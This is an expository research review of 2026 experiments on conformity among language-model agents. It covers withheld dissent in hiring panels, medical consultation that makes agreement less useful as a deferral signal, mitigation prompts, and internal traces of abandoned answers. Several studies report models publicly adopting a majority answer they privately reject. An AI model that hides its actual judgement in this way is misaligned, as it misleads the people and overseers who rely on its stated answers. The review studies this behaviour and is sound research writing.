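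## What experiments with groups of language models add

Asking people for their private judgement can change how they behave afterwards. Deutsch and Gerard found that people conform less once they have written down an answer. Experiments with language models can avoid this problem. An *agent* is a copy of a model that receives a question, some instructions and the other agents' messages. Software can send all of this to the agent twice, asking once for a public answer and once for an answer that nobody else will see, and then leave the private exchange out of everything the agent reads later.

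Experimenters can also script a dissenter, remove one, or replace what an agent was about to say with the majority's answer, then rerun the discussion with nothing else changed. A human group can't be rerun this way because its members would remember the first discussion.

These results may not hold for people. A model doesn't risk offending colleagues, and its private answer is only the one it produces when told in the prompt that the answer will be private. GPT-4o and people both drifted towards a single group of candidates in Gao and Bai's hiring experiment, but models and people differ on other points in this section.

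### How much silence a group can afford

In Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, a mathematical model describes how a few agents with the right answer might win over a group that is wrong. Each agent sees the public answers of several others. If the majority of those answers differs from the agent's own, three rates determine what follows:

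- The *withholding rate*, c, is the chance that the agent states the majority's answer instead of its own.
- The *internalisation rate*, a, is the chance that an agent who withholds then adopts the majority's answer privately too.
- The *net correction rate*, g, is how much more often open disagreement moves agents to the right answer than away from it.

Suppose only 100 agents out of 10,000 have the right answer, and a is 0.5. Agents reconsider in proportion to the disagreement they see, and 80% of those who reconsider end up with the right answer. The table shows what happens to the 100 over one round, ignoring a short delay before others react.

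| | If 30% withhold | If 70% withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold, then adopt the wrong answer | −15 | −35 |
| Speak, reconsider and end up wrong | −14 | −6 |
| Others who hear them, reconsider and end up right | +56 | +24 |
| Agents with the right answer afterwards | 127 | 83 |

Each correct agent who speaks wins over 0.8 others on average and has a 0.2 chance of being lost, so g is 0.6. The minority grows when the gain from speaking, (1 − c)g, exceeds the loss from silence, ca. That happens only if c is below

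g / (g + a)

which here is 0.6/1.1, or 0.55. Mansuri and colleagues call this the critical withholding rate. Above it, a small correct minority shrinks with every round, although a group that starts with enough correct members can still reach the right answer.

Silence does lasting damage when agents who keep quiet internalise the group's answer. If a were zero, the limit would rise to 1, because agents who kept quiet, like the fifth member of the hiring panel, would still have their own answer to offer in a later round.

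The formula also requires g to be positive, so people who reconsider must tend towards the truth. If reconsidering were no better than tossing a coin, g would be zero and the group could not recover even if everybody spoke. If it led to the wrong answer more often than not, a mistaken minority that spoke up could gradually shrink a correct majority, and the minority's silence would protect the group. The model assumes that reconsidering helps and calculates how much silence would cancel the benefit, so it doesn't show that dissent helps.

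### Hiring panels made of models

To test the prediction, Mansuri and colleagues had nine language models act as hiring panels of five. The panels chose between two candidates in a hidden-profile task. A shared briefing listed three good findings about the weaker candidate and one about the stronger. Most agents also had private notes that left the weaker candidate ahead by four findings to three, while up to three agents per panel had notes that put the stronger one ahead by five to four. In each of three rounds, every agent made a public recommendation and could reveal one of its notes.

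Some panels were told to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, some were given no instruction, and some were told that the team valued agreement. Agents withheld more as the pressure to agree increased. The further a panel's withholding rate was above its own critical rate, the less discussion improved its accuracy. The same pattern appeared on two of three other sets of tasks. The link was unclear on the third, which required agents to combine facts from several documents. The estimated net correction rate on that set was always negative, so the assumption that reconsidering tends to move agents towards the truth failed, but discussion still improved accuracy slightly.

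These comparisons can't establish that silence caused the smaller gains, so the researchers also controlled silence directly in four models. When the software replaced every public answer with the majority's, discussion brought almost no gain. This was nearly inevitable, because a group whose members all repeat the majority answer will end with the majority it started with. In the opposite and more informative test, the software published every agent's private answer, and only GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion. The other three models were already giving their private answers in public, so they had little hidden dissent to reveal.

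The researchers also counted an agent as withholding whenever it sided with the majority after privately giving an opposing answer, even if new evidence had changed its mind. The mathematical model underestimated how often panels recovered from a wrong start, because it tracks only answers and the extra recoveries came when private notes reached the group. As in hidden-profile experiments with people, sharing information could help a group recover when stating a preference could not.

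Models that reason step by step before answering were poor at sharing the decisive notes. They tended to share the notes that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, used the evidence it saw less well but shared more of the decisive notes, and it gained more from discussion.

### When agreement stops meaning anything

The panels had facts to exchange, but agents who all have the same information can still discuss it. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) examined how such discussion affects the agents' agreement. A hospital might use agreement to decide which of a system's answers a doctor should check.

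Three agents, each playing a different medical specialist, analysed an exam question separately and voted. A coordinator summarised their analyses, and the agents read the summary and voted again. The experiment used three models, 1,272 questions from the American medical licensing exam and 2,000 Vietnamese questions.

The last row of the table gives the AUROC, which measures how well the level of agreement identifies errors. It is the percentage of the time that a randomly chosen wrong answer has less agreement than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A score of 50 is no better than chance.

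| | One model, American exam: before | After | All models and exams: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents agree | 81% | 97% | 41–90% | 65–97% |
| Unanimous answer is right | 90% | 85% | 64–94% | 54–92% |
| All three agree on a wrong answer | 8% | 15% | 5–19% | 8–30% |
| AUROC | 69 | 54 | 62–69 | 54–57 |

After consultation, the final answer was right about as often as a simple majority of the first votes, within 1.2 percentage points. But agreement had become almost useless for finding mistakes, because the final votes no longer showed which unanimous groups had started out divided. On the American exam, unanimous groups were right 81–94% of the time if they had agreed from the start, but only 58–63% of the time if they had first split two to one.

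When the first vote was two to one and the lone agent was right, it adopted the majority's wrong answer 59–72% of the time. Lone agents who were wrong gave in somewhat more often, 63–78% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues then simulated the second vote. If lone agents gave in equally often whether they were right or wrong, the AUROC fell to about 54–57, much as it had in the experiment. If only the wrong ones gave in, it stayed between 61 and 68, even though just as many groups became unanimous. Agreement became less informative because lone agents gave in almost as often when they were right as when they were wrong, not because more groups agreed.

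Groups of three different models cast more varied first votes than groups of three copies of one model, and their unanimous answers were more often right before consultation (86% compared with 80%). After the members read the same summary, this advantage almost disappeared (73.5% compared with 72.7%). Letting members read one another's full analyses instead of a summary did not prevent the drop in reliability.

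The remedy is to keep the first votes. Suppose a doctor checks the 20% of answers with the least agreement. For the model shown separately in the table, the error rate among the remaining answers would be 10.2% if the hospital measured agreement by the first votes and 15.5% if it used the final votes. With no checking, the error rate would be 16.7%. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, so the exact figures may not carry over to a clinic. But the finding supports the earlier advice that review panels keep first ratings, and it comes from a setting where researchers know the right answers.

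### The price of standing firm

Hussain and Nielbo (2026) point out in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* that studies of conformity usually test only what happens when the group is wrong. Such tests can't show whether telling agents not to conform makes them judge each case on its merits or never change their minds, because the two behaviours differ only when the group is right.

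Hussain and Nielbo measured *resistance* and *receptivity* in 23 models. Resistance is how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers unanimously give a wrong one, and receptivity is how often it gives up a wrong answer when they unanimously give the right one. With no special instructions, models facing wrong peers gave up 22.8% of their correct answers on general-knowledge questions, 54.8% on hard science questions and 71.0% on obscure facts. Receptivity rose in the same order, from about 60% to 94%, so models relied on their peers most where they were least able to check an answer themselves.

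Hussain and Nielbo then tried six remedies. Five asked for an immediate answer, and each of these made models less receptive to correct answers on average. The strongest earlier method, which prompts a model to reflect, raised resistance on general knowledge by 7.9 percentage points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. To avoid this loss of receptivity, Hussain and Nielbo wrote another instruction, which told models to favour neither the majority nor their own first answer and to change only for a reason they could name. It raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

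At those rates, the reflection prompt helps on balance only if an agent correctly disagrees with a wrong group about twice as often as it wrongly disagrees with a right one, which is seldom likely. When agents in the medical study split two to one, the lone agent was right in roughly 30% of cases and the pair in 40–61%.

The sixth remedy, working through the question before answering, was a partial exception. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model could often derive the answer, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall it changed neither reliably, and on the hard science questions and obscure facts it had the same trade-off as the other remedies. A correct derivation adds evidence about who is right, which an instruction to be firm does not. This may also explain why reasoning did not help Mansuri's hiring panels, since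 in a hidden profile an agent that reasons carefully from its own notes will usually become surer of the wrong candidate.

### One ally, or one open objector

In Asch's experiments, a single partner who answered correctly removed most of the participants' errors. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 models for the same effect. Each model saw the answers of seven scripted peers before answering questions it could get right alone. Models adopted the peers' wrong answer 13.3% of the time when all seven gave it and 14.1% of the time when one of the seven was right, which is no real difference.

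The average combines opposite effects in larger and smaller models. With an ally, the four largest models conformed slightly less, by 0.6 to 3.5 points, while five smaller ones conformed more. Small and medium-sized models dropped the wrong answer only as the number of correct peers approached a majority, as though they were counting votes. An ally may make disagreement less frightening for people, but models may not have that fear.

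A correct answer from an ally could even make models more likely to follow a wrong majority if the ally had a different group label. Models followed the majority 16.7% of the time when they shared its label, such as "Group Blue", and 21.4% of the time when a peer with the opposite label gave the only correct answer. Asking models to explain their reasoning removed most of these effects.

Other experiments give conflicting results about allies. Hussain and Nielbo found that one correct dissenter reduced conformity from 22.8% to 15.3% on general knowledge. They used four peers instead of seven, so one dissenter made up a larger share of the group, and they tested no models as small as the smallest in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer made little difference in their study. In Asch's groups, by contrast, even a dissenter who was further from the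 truth than the majority made people more likely to answer correctly. Soffer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which mistaken dissenters did reduce conformity in models, so the evidence is too mixed to conclude that models lack this effect.

An ally might matter more in a group where most members secretly agree with the dissenter. This happens in *pluralistic ignorance*, where most people privately reject a norm but go along with it because each thinks they are alone. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), groups of 20 agents discussed policies such as a compulsory return to the office. The prompts gave 16 of the agents private reasons to oppose the policy, along with the information that others seemed to support it. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these opponents did not object in public.

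After two rounds, one participant admitted to serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. This produced a large rise in open opposition in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in at most 26% with each of the other seven models, and in none with one of those seven. YS contrasts this with human societies, where hidden opposition has sometimes surfaced suddenly, as when the Berlin Wall fell. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because people remember the revolutions that happened and forget the lone objectors whom everyone ignored.

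The experiment also made conformity likely by telling opponents to try to fit in and by counting neutral remarks as conforming. Without the instruction to fit in or the claim that others agreed, between 52% and 92% of opponents still did not object. But their private opposition was only a line in a prompt, so an agent that dropped it was not necessarily hiding a belief.

### What remains after an agent gives in

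Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside the model for traces of an abandoned view instead of asking the model about it. They used questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, a model has to get from the church to Spain and then to Madrid. Scripted peers then all answered "Rome", and nobody mentioned Spain or Italy.

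As the agent began its second answer, the researchers used a technique that estimates which words a model's internal activity is preparing it to say. They measured how much more often the original middle step, here Spain, ranked among the top 100 words than an unrelated place did. Among agents that had just given in, the difference was 85 percentage points in one model, 22 and 24 in two others, and 3 in the fourth. When the researchers hid the agent's first answer from it, the difference was between 25 and 43 points in all four models. The agents could therefore work out the step towards Madrid from the question, without rereading their earlier answer, while saying "Rome".

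Ni and Zou call these agents silent dissenters but do not claim that they believe their first answer. The agents that gave in also showed traces of the middle step behind their peers' answer. Ni and Zou also pushed the agents' internal activity towards the step behind the original answer. This brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases in one model and 19% in another, more often than a push towards an unrelated place did. It had no effect in the other two models. Where it worked, the original step was still usable and not just a leftover association.

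Hiding an agent's first answer from it also changed how often it gave in, but the direction of the change depended on the model. One model followed its peers on 8% of questions when it could see its first answer and on 89% when it could not, which resembles the effect of writing an answer down in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. Another followed its peers less when its first answer was hidden, on 71% of questions instead of 90%.

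Ni and Zou tested whether a group does better by counting any traces agents keep of the views they abandon, instead of their stated answers. In free debates between three copies of each model, the most common stated answer after one round of discussion was right at least as often as the most common hidden one in all four models. A hidden answer can show that agents agree less than their stated answers suggest, but it can also be wrong.
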